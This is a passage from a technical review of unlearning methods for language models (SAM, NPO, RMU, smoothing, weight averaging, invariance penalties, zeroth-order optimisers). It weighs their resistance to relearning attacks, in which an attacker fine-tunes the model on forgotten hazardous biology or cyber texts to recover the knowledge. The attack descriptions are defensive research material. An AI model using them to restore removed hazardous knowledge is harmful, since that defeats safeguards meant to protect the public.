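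That can't be the whole explanation, because GradDiff has no fading weight. SAM changes GradDiff's update only through the curvature of the log-probability, yet GradDiff gained more resistance to relearning than NPO did.

### Does SAM lead to low curvature?

Fan and colleagues use the slope penalty to argue that SAM reduces curvature. Once training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient of $\ell_f + \rho\|g\|$ is zero, they conclude that the curvature along $v$ must be low. Leaving the retain loss aside, the condition for such a point is

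$$g + \rho Hv = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Hv = -\frac{g}{\rho}$$

and the curvature along the gradient is

$$v^\top H v = -\frac{\|g\|}{\rho}$$

This curvature is zero only if the gradient is also zero. Otherwise it is negative, and its magnitude can be large because $\rho$ is small. For example, with $\rho = 0.01$, a gradient of length 0.05 requires a curvature of $-5$.

The argument also fails when the gradient is zero. The direction $v$ is then undefined, because it would require dividing by zero, and the condition puts no limit on the Hessian. For the toy loss $0.1 + 50a^2 + 2b^2$ from the first section, the point $a = b = 0$ minimises the loss with or without the slope penalty, but the curvature along $a$ there is still 100.

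Adding the retain loss changes the condition to $Hv = -(g + \lambda g_r)/\rho$. The right-hand side is zero only where the forget gradient and the weighted retain gradient cancel, which is also where ordinary unlearning, without SAM, would stop. Elsewhere, dividing by $\rho = 0.01$ multiplies their sum by 100.

SAM may never settle at a stationary point, as the title of *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) suggests. For a single weight $a$ with loss $50a^2$ and $\rho = 0.01$, SAM shifts the weight another 0.01 away from the minimum at zero before computing the gradient. The gradient therefore always has a size of at least 1, however close $a$ is to the minimum. With a fixed learning rate, the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum.

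There is a better argument that SAM lowers curvature. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, studied a loss with a whole connected set of equally good minima and asked which of them each version of SAM prefers. They describe the minima by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures along its principal directions:

- Minimising the true worst-case loss favours minima where the largest eigenvalue is small.
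- Minimising the loss after one gradient step, with its exact derivative, favours minima where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small, which says little about the sharpest direction.
- Running SAM as people actually run it, without the extra derivative term, does reduce the largest eigenvalue, provided each step uses the whole dataset.

SAM's two shortcuts together give the intended result, although each is misleading alone. Wen and colleagues trace this to the gradient gradually lining up with the sharpest direction under SAM's update rule. With one example per step, SAM instead reduces the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. At the intermediate batch sizes usual in unlearning, the gradient does not necessarily line up this way.

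Their theorems don't fit unlearning well. They assume that the loss has minima to move along, but GradDiff's forget loss has no lower bound and NPO's approaches zero without reaching it. They also describe very long training, on the order of $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps. At $\rho = 0.01$, that is around 10,000 steps even with a very large learning rate of 1, ignoring constants that depend on the loss. Fan and colleagues trained for 125 steps. For such a short run, it is safer to predict that SAM pushes the model towards weights where the forget loss is less steep. SAM may also lower the curvature, but this has to be measured.

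### Results on hazardous biology

Fan and colleagues ran their main relearning tests on Zephyr and the WMDP biology questions, and averaged the scores over five random trials.

The benchmark comes with its own texts for unlearning. Li and colleagues collected the biology papers on which the exam questions were based. They chose general Wikipedia articles for the retain set, because texts too close to the subject could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

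The table converts unlearning effectiveness back into accuracy on the questions. The last column gives the model's advantage over guessing at that point as a share of the original model's advantage (40.5 percentage points).

| Method | Attack | Unlearning effectiveness | Accuracy | Share of original advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | 0.74 | 26% | 2% |
| NPO | 20 texts, one pass | 0.57 | 43% | 44% |
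| NPO+SAM | 20 texts, one pass | 0.70 | 30% | 12% |
| NPO+SAM | 20 texts, three passes | 0.59 | 41% | 40% |
| NPO+SAM | 40 texts, one pass | 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| NPO | 60 texts, one pass | 0.37 | 63% | 94% |
| NPO+SAM | 60 texts, one pass | 0.45 | 55% | 74% |

After the smallest attack, the plain NPO model has recovered 44% of its advantage, while the SAM model has recovered only 12%. But fine-tuning on 60 short texts restores about three-quarters of the advantage despite SAM, and the gain in unlearning effectiveness falls from 0.13 to 0.08. Fan and colleagues wrote in their lay summary for the conference that the method "stops relearning", but on these numbers it only slows it.

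Training on more texts helped the attacker more than repeating a smaller set. Three passes over 20 texts brought accuracy back to 41%, while one pass over 60 texts brought it back to 55%. Both attacks took about the same computation, since the model processed 60 texts in each. The larger set may have reactivated more of the old knowledge, or it may have contained more of the exam answers. These scores aren't enough to tell which.

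RMU gains 0.03 from SAM in the attack with 20 texts, which is small enough to be partly chance. With about 1,270 biology questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.014. RMU's gain is about twice that, and NPO's is about nine times that. Averaging over five trials reduces the effect of chance in any one attack, but not the error from the choice of questions, because every trial uses the same ones.

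### The cost to the model's other abilities

These gains build on NPO unlearning, which had already done a lot of damage. NPO cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 44%, removing over two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, even though most of the test has nothing to do with hazardous biology.

Such damage is avoidable. In an early version of their work, Li and colleagues tested CUT, which like RMU changes the hidden states on hazardous text. It reduced Zephyr's biology accuracy to 29.3% and kept MMLU at 57.0%. So the kind of method that preserved general ability best also gained least from SAM. A developer who chose NPO+SAM over RMU for its larger gain might lose much more general ability by switching methods than by adding SAM.

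### Choosing the radius

Fan and colleagues' scores show that the model trained with a radius of 0.1 still forgot the biology but lost its general ability, which doesn't match their explanation that it failed to unlearn. In the two-weight example, a large radius made the forget gradient much longer and left the retain gradient unchanged, which may explain the lost ability. If so, raising $\lambda$ along with $\rho$ might let a developer use a larger radius with less damage.

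A radius of 0.01 is tiny for OPTML-Group's released GradDiff+SAM model, *GradDiff-Unlearned w/ SAM Model on Task "WMDP"*, which has 7.24 billion weights. A shift of total length 0.01, spread evenly, would change each weight by about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, that step has a total length of about 0.85, or 85 times the radius used in SAM training.

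The direction of a shift matters more than its length, though. SAM shifts the weights in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, while most directions in such a large space barely affect it. To first order, a random change would need a length of about 850 to raise the forget loss as much as SAM's shift of 0.01 does. An attacker's step lies somewhere between these extremes, so we can't judge from the distances alone whether a radius is large enough.

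### Why RMU gains so little

Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's small gain to how few layers it changes, and they also tried shifting the weights in layers 1 to 7 instead of only 5 to 7.

The wider shift covers every layer that can affect RMU's forget loss. As Li and colleagues describe it, RMU computes this loss from the hidden states at the last of the three layers it updates, here layer 7. Layers 8 to 32 cannot change those hidden states, so their forget gradient is exactly zero and SAM has no direction in which to shift their weights. An attacker's prediction loss, however, depends on all 32 layers. Fine-tuning could teach the last 25 to recover useful information from the noise that RMU produces, and no choice of layers for the shift would prepare the model for that. A defender would have to use a forget loss that depends on the model's final output, as NPO's and GradDiff's do.

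### Copyrighted text and unrelated fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues also tested SAM on both parts of MUSE, News and Books, and report that it made the unlearned models more resistant to relearning there too. The strength of those attacks is unclear because the text gives 75 to 125 relearning samples, but a table caption gives 200 to 600. The difference matters because on WMDP the protection shrank noticeably when the number of relearning texts rose from 20 to 60.

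Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned biology model by fine-tuning it on unrelated data: news articles from AG News, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and film reviews from SST-2. They say SAM consistently improves resistance across their experiments, but they show the results for unrelated data only as a chart. Without exact scores, it is hard to judge whether SAM protects better against accidental relearning than against an attacker with 60 forget texts.

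## Other ways to smooth the forget loss

At each training step, SAM prepares the model for the single weight change that appears to do the most damage. Fan and colleagues also combined NPO with four other smoothing methods and attacked the resulting models in the same way. All four had already been used in research on image classifiers, to protect against altered pictures rather than altered weights.

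### Random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the worst loss near the current weights with the average loss near them:

$$\ell_f^{\text{RS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every weight. Fan and colleagues estimate the average from three random draws, so each step takes four gradients (three forget and one retain), compared with three for SAM.

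The average responds to different features of the loss than the maximum does. For every random change that moves the weights uphill, an equally likely one moves them downhill, so the slope cancels out. To leading order, what remains is

$$\ell_f^{\text{RS}}(\theta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, or the total curvature over all directions. In the earlier example with gradient $(3, 4)$ and curvatures of 100 and 1, SAM raised the first entry of the gradient from 3 to 3.6. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, averaged over three draws, also shifts that entry by about 0.6, but as often down as up, and over many steps the shifts cancel. Random noise changes the course of training only where the curvature varies from place to place.

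Cohen and colleagues made the method well known for images in 2019. Their classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. If the vote is decisive enough, they can prove that no change to the picture below a certain size would alter the result. This guarantee doesn't carry over to unlearning, because it applies to the vote, whereas a released language model runs once, with fixed weights and no noise. It would also hold only within a fixed distance of those weights, and an attacker can change them by more than that.

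### Penalties on slope and curvature

The gradient penalty adds the slope of the forget loss to the loss itself:

$$\ell_f^{\text{GP}}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

In 2021, Finlay and Oberman penalised the slope of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, which limits how far a small change to the image can raise the loss. The same penalty applied to a model's weights approximates SAM to first order. A developer can estimate the penalty's gradient from two points a distance $\rho$ apart, which gives SAM's update with the same amount of computation.

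The gradient penalty and SAM might perform almost identically at matched strengths, but Fan and colleagues compared SAM with a penalty that pushes far more strongly towards low slope. They searched for the penalty's weight between 1 and 10, at least 100 times the radius of 0.01 they chose for SAM. In the example above, a weight of 1 turns the gradient $(3, 4)$ into $(63, 4.8)$, so the penalty determines most of the update. Their test therefore provides little evidence about how well the approximation works.

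The curvature penalty adds a measure of how much the gradient changes over a short step of length $\mu$ along its own direction $v$:

$$\ell_f^{\text{CR}}(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta+\mu v) - \nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

For small $\mu$, the added term is about $\gamma\mu\|Hv\|$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on image inputs in 2019. It acts directly on the quantity that Fan and colleagues argue SAM drives to zero, but it takes a lot of compute. The penalty contains gradients at two points, and differentiating it requires a Hessian product at each. A simple implementation takes about four forget gradients and one retain gradient per step.

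Both penalties have a weakness with NPO. Its weight on a forget text fades as the text becomes less likely, which shrinks the slope of the NPO loss and much of its curvature. Training can therefore reduce either penalty by making the forget texts even less likely, without flattening the prediction loss that an attacker minimises.

### Averaging checkpoints

Weight averaging leaves the loss alone. It keeps a running mean of the weights at several points during training, and the developer releases the mean instead of the final weights. After $n$ checkpoints, the next one enters as

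$$\theta_{\text{WA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{\text{WA}} + \theta_t}{n+1}$$

Averaging the weights from several training checkpoints requires no extra gradients, only memory for a second copy of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help networks generalise, and Chen and colleagues applied it to adversarial training in 2020. Near a minimum, training often jumps back and forth across a narrow valley, and the mean of the checkpoints lies closer to the valley floor. For example, with the loss $50a^2$, checkpoints at $a = 0.05$ and $a = -0.05$ each have a loss 0.125 above the minimum, while their mean is exactly at the minimum.

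An unlearning run of 125 steps may not get near a minimum. Fan and colleagues start averaging weights at step 100 and add a checkpoint every five steps, which gives six checkpoints if they include the last. If the weights were still moving steadily in one direction, their mean would be roughly the model from step 112 or 113. Averaging would then be equivalent to stopping a little early, and the right comparison would be plain NPO stopped at that step.

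It is also somewhat unclear which weights they averaged. Their main text defines $\theta_t$ as the weights of a run that solves the SAM problem, which would make this a combination of SAM and averaging. But in their list of settings, they call the method "NPO + SWA" (for stochastic weight averaging) and give no SAM radius for it. The results fit plain NPO better, because if the run had used SAM, averaging would have removed most of SAM's protection against the longest attack.

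### How they compare with SAM

The table shows unlearning effectiveness on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing scores about 0.75 and the original model about 0.35. The gradient counts are rough estimates for one training step.

| Method | Gradients per step | MMLU | No attack | 20 texts, one pass | 20 texts, two passes | 20 texts, three passes | 40 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass |
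|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2 | 44% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| NPO+SAM | 3 | 42% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| NPO + random noise | 4 | 41% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 5 | 43% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 3 | 45% | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 2 | 46% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

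Every method beats plain NPO under every attack, and none beats SAM. The ranking of the other four depends on the attack. Weight averaging does as well as SAM after one pass over 20 texts and nearly as well after two. It needs no extra gradient computations and has the highest MMLU score in the table, but after a third pass its score under attack falls from 0.61 to 0.43. The curvature penalty protects less at first but is the only alternative still above 0.5 after three passes. With 60 texts, all four score between 0.40 and 0.43, so an attacker with a few dozen texts recovers most of the knowledge whichever of the four the defender used.

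Random noise can be compared with SAM's worst-case perturbation. After an attack makes one pass over 20 texts, random noise adds 0.08 to effectiveness, compared with 0.13 for SAM, and with 40 texts the two tie. After three passes over 20 texts, random noise adds only 0.05, compared with 0.22 for SAM. An attacker who repeats the same few texts probably keeps pushing the weights in similar directions. SAM trains against such a push, while random noise in billions of dimensions has almost no component along any one direction. A larger and more varied set of texts may spread the attack over more directions, which would suit random noise better.

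This explanation is tentative, because the gradient penalty also targets the steepest direction but ends at 0.43 after three passes, no better than noise. The methods also differ in perturbation size and in how finely Fan and colleagues tuned them. The table does show that a defence can look almost as good as SAM against one short attack and then fail with two more passes over the same data.

The curvature penalty's results are some evidence against Fan and colleagues' explanation of why SAM works. If SAM helped mainly by lowering $\|Hv\|$, a method that penalises $\|Hv\|$ directly should do at least as well. The curvature penalty does worse than SAM under every attack, although poor tuning or NPO's shrinking gradient could explain the difference.

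### Averaging along a curve between two models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, average over two separate unlearning runs instead of several moments in one run. Earlier research had found that a path of low loss often connects two separately trained networks, a property known as mode connectivity. For unlearning, the whole path should have low prediction loss on the retain set and high prediction loss on the forget set. Their procedure has three steps:

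1. They unlearn the same original model twice, for example with different random seeds, which gives weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.
2. They train a third set of weights, $\theta_{12}$, which bends the curve between the two so that every point on it forgets and retains well:

$$\phi(t) = \theta_{12} + (1-t)^2\,(\theta_1 - \theta_{12}) + t^2\,(\theta_2 - \theta_{12}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

3. They take three evenly spaced points on the curve and average them with the two endpoints.

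If the three points are at $t = 1/4$, $1/2$ and $3/4$, the result is $0.375\,\theta_1 + 0.25\,\theta_{12} + 0.375\,\theta_2$. The method needs about three training runs where NPO needs one, but the released model is no larger or slower.

On WMDP, NPO reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 63.7% to 24.1%, and the averaged model scored 21.5%. Cheng and Amiri count the lower score as better forgetting, but guessing gives 25%, so the NPO model already had no measurable knowledge to remove. The further fall may only mean that the averaged model favours certain answer letters.

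The relearning test is more informative. Cheng and Amiri removed cybersecurity knowledge, fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text, and found that the averaged model preserved the unlearning much better than plain NPO. They give the result only as a chart and don't include NPO+SAM. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is also a mild attack compared with fine-tuning on samples from the forget set. It is also unclear whether the curve matters, since a plain average of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ might do as well without the third training run.

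Cheng and Amiri attribute the resistance to a smoother loss, but two of their other findings complicate that. First, when they traced curves between models, the smoother curves joined models that had unlearned badly. The barrier, which is the largest rise in the forget scores above the curve's worse endpoint, fell from 18.1 for a model of 1 billion weights that had to forget 1% of the data to zero for a model of 8 billion that had to forget 10%. Second, a region can be flat by one measure of forgetting and very uneven by another. Along a curve between two RMU models on the MUSE news articles, the memorisation scores hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage, which reflects how easily an outsider can tell what was in the training data, swung between +100 and −100.

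### Penalising the loss of a later task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, started from accidental relearning, where a customer fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose. They borrow from invariant risk minimisation, a method for training a model that is already optimal in several different settings, so that no single setting calls for adjusting it. In their version, each setting is a possible fine-tuning task:

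$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\ell_i(w \circ \theta;\, D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the full unlearning loss (including the retain loss), $D$ is a fine-tuning dataset, and $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss on $D$. The number $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1, and the penalty is small when changing $w$ slightly would not change the loss.

This looks like SAM's slope penalty, but it covers far less. SAM penalises the slope of the forget loss over billions of weights, while this method penalises the slope of a different loss with respect to one number. If $w$ multiplies the model's output scores, as in the original method, the derivative for a single token is

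$$\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

where $z_j$ is the score of candidate token $j$, $p_j$ its probability and $y$ the correct token. Suppose there are two candidates with scores 2 and 0, so that the model gives the first a probability of 88%. If the first is correct 88% of the time, the derivative averages zero. If it is always correct, the derivative is −0.24, because the model should be more confident. The penalty thus encourages the right level of confidence on $D$. It places no direct limit on how steeply the forget loss rises when the weights change.

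Wang and colleagues suggest that their method probably makes the loss smoother, which would explain why their models fine-tune well, but they did not measure smoothness. They attribute the resistance to relearning to the direction of the weight changes, comparing the change made by unlearning with the change made by fine-tuning afterwards. For NPO, the cosine between the two was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the change made by unlearning. For NPO with the invariance penalty, it was 0.09, so the two changes were nearly perpendicular. This is a plausible way to resist relearning without a flat loss. However, they also treat alignment with the original model's fine-tuning direction as a warning sign, and that alignment was higher with the penalty (0.36) than for plain NPO (0.16).

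The method worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained Zephyr to unlearn biology, then fine-tuned it to convergence on each of six unrelated tasks, including school mathematics, film reviews and news classification. The method raised unlearning effectiveness, averaged over three points during fine-tuning, from 0.42 to 0.65 for RMU and from 0.47 to 0.56 for NPO. The penalty used only the mathematics problems, but the protection extended to the other five tasks. Adding two more datasets to the penalty didn't help, and using the hazardous texts gave less protection, probably because the penalty then works against the forgetting.

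Results on the MUSE news articles were more mixed. Fine-tuning an NPO model on common-sense reasoning questions raised its verbatim memorisation from 2.53 to 57.27, close to the original 58.40. With the penalty, it stayed at zero. Knowledge memorisation still reached 48.68 with the penalty, compared with 64.96 without, so the protected model could still answer many questions about the articles.

In another test, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the method and TAR, the defence that simulates whole fine-tuning runs, both averaged 0.70 under unrelated fine-tuning, while plain NPO averaged 0.61. Training with the method took 118 minutes, about eight times as long as with plain NPO, while TAR took 7,442 minutes, or roughly five days.

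Wang and colleagues compared their method with SAM only in a direct relearning attack that made one pass over 60 forget texts. The last two columns below give Fan and colleagues' scores for an attack of the same nominal size.

| Method | Wang and colleagues, before | Wang and colleagues, after | Fan and colleagues, before | Fan and colleagues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
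| NPO+SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| NPO + invariance | 0.56 | 0.50 | – | – |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| RMU+SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| RMU + invariance | 0.68 | 0.54 | – | – |

SAM resists this attack better than the invariance penalty with either unlearning method. Wang and colleagues reply that SAM benefits from prior knowledge of the kind of attack. That is fair, but their tests with unrelated tasks don't include SAM, so they don't show whether SAM or the penalty is better against accidental relearning.

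The two sets of scores also disagree about SAM. RMU+SAM starts at 0.66 in both, but ends at 0.60 in one and 0.40 in the other. That difference of 0.20 is far larger than the 0.03 that SAM added to RMU after 20 texts in Fan and colleagues' tests. Plain RMU ends at 0.36 in both, but this doesn't show that the attacks were equally strong, because 0.36 is about where the original model scores, and even a weak attack can reach that floor. Three researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't a case of an outside group failing to repeat a result. The learning rate or the length of the texts may have differed. A score for SAM after "60 texts, one pass" therefore means little without the rest of the settings.

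The NPO models differ even before the attack. Wang and colleagues chose the version that best preserved general ability. It kept MMLU at 56.7%, but its unlearning effectiveness was 0.52, less than halfway from the original model to chance. NPO+SAM dropped only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54, so SAM preserved unlearning that was rather shallow.

### Simpler optimisers

All the methods so far change the loss or average the weights. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the unlearning loss and changed the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates. Most unlearning uses Adam, which works from the full gradient. They found that optimisers that use less information often made the unlearning harder to undo. The team includes Fan and three of his co-authors.

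One group of optimisers keeps only the sign of each entry in the update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\;\mathrm{sign}(m)$$

where $m$ is the direction the optimiser would otherwise have taken and $\eta$ the learning rate. Every weight then moves by the same amount, up or down. Lang and colleagues argue that rounding the updates makes the model more tolerant of small weight changes. The connection is loose, because the weights themselves keep their full precision. Sign-based optimisers did help when Lang and colleagues compressed the finished model to four bits per weight, which can also bring back unlearned text. Against relearning they beat Adam only occasionally.

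Zeroth-order optimisation goes further and never computes a gradient. It measures the loss at pairs of points on either side of the current weights and estimates the slope from the differences:

$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i) - f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, and $f$ is the whole unlearning loss. If the true gradient is $(3, 4)$, the direction $(1, 0)$ gives the estimate $(3, 0)$. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives zero, because the loss has zero slope in that direction. The estimates are right on average, up to a scale factor, but each one is very noisy. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

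Averaged over the random directions, this estimate follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_u[f(\theta+\mu u)]$, a version of the loss smoothed by random noise. Lang and colleagues use this to link zeroth-order optimisation to randomised smoothing. The amount of smoothing depends on $\mu$, and at the small values usually used to estimate a slope, the smoothed loss is almost the same as the original. Where the loss is quadratic, smoothing doesn't change the gradient at all.

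Lang and colleagues' results also suggest that something besides flatness is involved. After 100 relearning steps on the MUSE books, ordinary randomised smoothing did best among the gradient-based alternatives, and zeroth-order optimisation did better still. They then mixed the weights of an Adam model with those of each of the other models in varying proportions. Mixtures of Adam and sign-based models worked as well as the models themselves, so the two seem to occupy the same region of the landscape, but mixtures of Adam and zeroth-order models did not work as well. They conclude that zeroth-order optimisation leads to a separate region that is harder to disturb, though such a region is not necessarily flat.

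Zeroth-order optimisation is a poor unlearning method by itself. Before any attack, it left more of the MUSE books in the model than the other optimisers did and damaged retained knowledge more. Lang and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid for WMDP and the MUSE books that alternates 20 steps of Adam with 20 zeroth-order steps and always ends on a zeroth-order round. Rounds of 5 or 100 steps worked about as well. Taking half as many zeroth-order steps as Adam steps weakened resistance to attack, while reducing Adam's share instead slightly weakened the forgetting.

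In the reported experiments, the hybrid resisted relearning better than SAM on both benchmarks. The WMDP attacks trained NPO and RMU models on 40 forget texts for several passes. The hybrid beat SAM throughout, but pure zeroth-order optimisation overtook the hybrid in the longer attacks. On the MUSE books, the hybrid also beat SAM when the attacker fine-tuned on the retain set, where reteaching is a less likely explanation for any recovered knowledge. These results are in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

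The training settings also favour the hybrid. On WMDP, Lang and colleagues trained with Adam and the other gradient-based optimisers for 150 steps, at learning rates between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. They trained the hybrid for up to 400 steps, at rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, and kept the checkpoint that best preserved general ability. A full hybrid run includes 200 Adam steps, more than the Adam baseline takes, possibly at several times the learning rate. Longer training or a higher learning rate could account for some of the hybrid's resistance.

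The same experiments show a cost of SAM that MMLU understates. Lang and colleagues averaged three tests of common sense, truthfulness and school science, on which Zephyr scored 53.3 before unlearning:

| Optimiser | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 33.1 | 53.4 |
| Sign-based Adam | 30.0 | 49.1 |
| SAM | 26.7 | 52.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| Hybrid | 35.9 | 48.9 |

NPO+SAM halves the original score, leaving it 6.4 points below plain NPO's. In Fan and colleagues' tests, however, SAM lowered NPO's MMLU accuracy by only two points. The hybrid does better than SAM when combined with NPO but worse when combined with RMU. With RMU, pure zeroth-order optimisation lowers the score by nearly 12 points, while Adam doesn't lower it. Some of the zeroth-order method's resistance with RMU may come from general damage, since fine-tuning on 40 biology texts must repair more in a model that has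 also lost other abilities.

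## Independent tests and longer attacks

All the tests of SAM against relearning described so far come from Fan and colleagues or from teams that share members with theirs. Four other groups have since tested NPO+SAM on language models. Three attacked the unlearned models, two of them for far longer than Fan and colleagues did. The fourth measured only how much ability the models lost.

### One hundred passes over the forgotten facts

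Xiao and colleagues ran the strictest test. They added SAM to six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and tested each model with the held-out relearning test, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and the model is then scored on the other 20%. The facts came from 203 WMDP cybersecurity questions (Cyber), 144 WMDP biology questions (Bio) and a list of dated twentieth-century events (Years). The forget set contains three short statements for each WMDP question.

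The attacker made 100 passes over the training facts, or 30 for Years. On Cyber, it trained on about 490 statements 100 times each, whereas the largest WMDP attacks by Fan and colleagues processed 60 texts. Xiao and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten passes at a time (three for Years) and reported the highest average, so in effect the attacker stops when accuracy is highest.

Accuracy here is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. If a model puts 40% on the right answer and 20% on each of the other three, it scores 40% for that question, although it would get full marks in an ordinary exam. Random guessing averages 25% under both methods.

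MLP Breaking is a forget loss that acts on the outputs of the network's feed-forward blocks, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. On forget texts, it trains these outputs to be perpendicular to those of the original model.

CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), by Sondej and Yang, is a filter that developers can add to any forget loss. It finds the directions that dominate a layer's activations and gradients and removes them from each weight update, so that unlearning disturbs fewer of the features that many texts share.

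The table gives accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the defender. The original model scored 57.6% on Cyber, 64.0% on Bio and 68.4% on Years. Xiao and colleagues call the first method gradient ascent, but they pair it with a retain loss, which makes it GradDiff.

| Method | Cyber | Cyber, with SAM | Bio | Bio, with SAM | Years | Years, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 63.7 |
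| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 47.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 36.9 |

SAM did not protect NPO from the attack on Cyber. Unlearning had lowered accuracy to 23.9% with NPO and 27.7% with NPO+SAM, and the attack brought both back to the original model's level. On Bio, NPO+SAM's accuracy after the attack was almost 5 points below plain NPO's, but it still regained about 95% of the original model's advantage over guessing. GradDiff, which gained more from SAM than NPO or RMU did in Fan and colleagues' tests, followed the same pattern as NPO here.

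The attacker never trained on these recovered facts, so NPO+SAM had left most of the knowledge in the weights, at least on Cyber and Bio.

Small differences in the table mean little, because 20% of the questions is only about 41 on Cyber and 29 on Bio. One question changes the score by about 2.4 points on Cyber and 3.4 on Bio, so NPO+SAM's advantage on Bio is less than two questions. Xiao and colleagues give a single score for each setting, with no error bars.

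Xiao and colleagues also don't control for what the fine-tuning itself teaches, because they compare the attacked models with the original model before any fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate does allow for this. GradDiff ended at 69.0% on Bio, 5 points above the original model, perhaps because the attack also made the model better at this type of question. A return to 57.7% may therefore fall slightly short of full recovery.

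The test may not have been fair to SAM. Xiao and colleagues stopped each unlearning run when the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen to a limit, and they set a different limit for each method. On Cyber, they let this loss rise by 58% for NPO but only 10% for NPO+SAM. This could count in SAM's favour, since the NPO+SAM model forgot nearly as much and resisted the attack equally well with much less disruption. But NPO+SAM might have resisted the attack better if unlearning had run longer. On Bio, where the limits were closer (42% and 31%), SAM did have a small advantage.

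### SAM on top of a gradient filter

SAM gave its best results when combined with CIR. With MLP Breaking + CIR, accuracy on Cyber was 37.2% after the attack, and adding SAM lowered it to 28.5%, barely above guessing. General ability did not fall, with MMLU at 65.3% with SAM and 65.0% without, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

This was the lowest Cyber score in the experiment. It beat minor-component unlearning, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, which ended at 31.6% when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR. Their main results table omits the SAM rows for readability, and their text describes SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent.

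"Inconsistent" is a fair description. On Bio, MLP Breaking + CIR did slightly worse with SAM, while RMU + CIR, which had gained only 1.3 points on Cyber, improved from 47.6% to 33.0%. There is no obvious reason why SAM would mainly help one method on Cyber and the other on Bio. Each of the two large gains amounts to about four questions, so chance could explain some of the inconsistency.

The gain for RMU + CIR on Bio also came with a drop in MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%. The stopping rule did not detect this damage because the loss on Wikipedia text was slightly lower with SAM than without it. Some of the extra resistance may come from the model being weaker in general.

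MLP Breaking also gained about 10 points on Bio from SAM without the filter. The table shows a similar gain on Cyber, but that entry is doubtful because the MLP Breaking + SAM rows for Cyber and Years are identical in all five reported figures, including MMLU and the accuracy before the attack. Two models that unlearned different facts are very unlikely to match exactly on all five, so this may be a copying error.

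Without the two doubtful entries, 16 comparisons of models with and without SAM remain. In ten of them, SAM changed the final accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. In the other six, SAM made the model harder to attack, lowering the final accuracy by 2.5 to 14.6 points.

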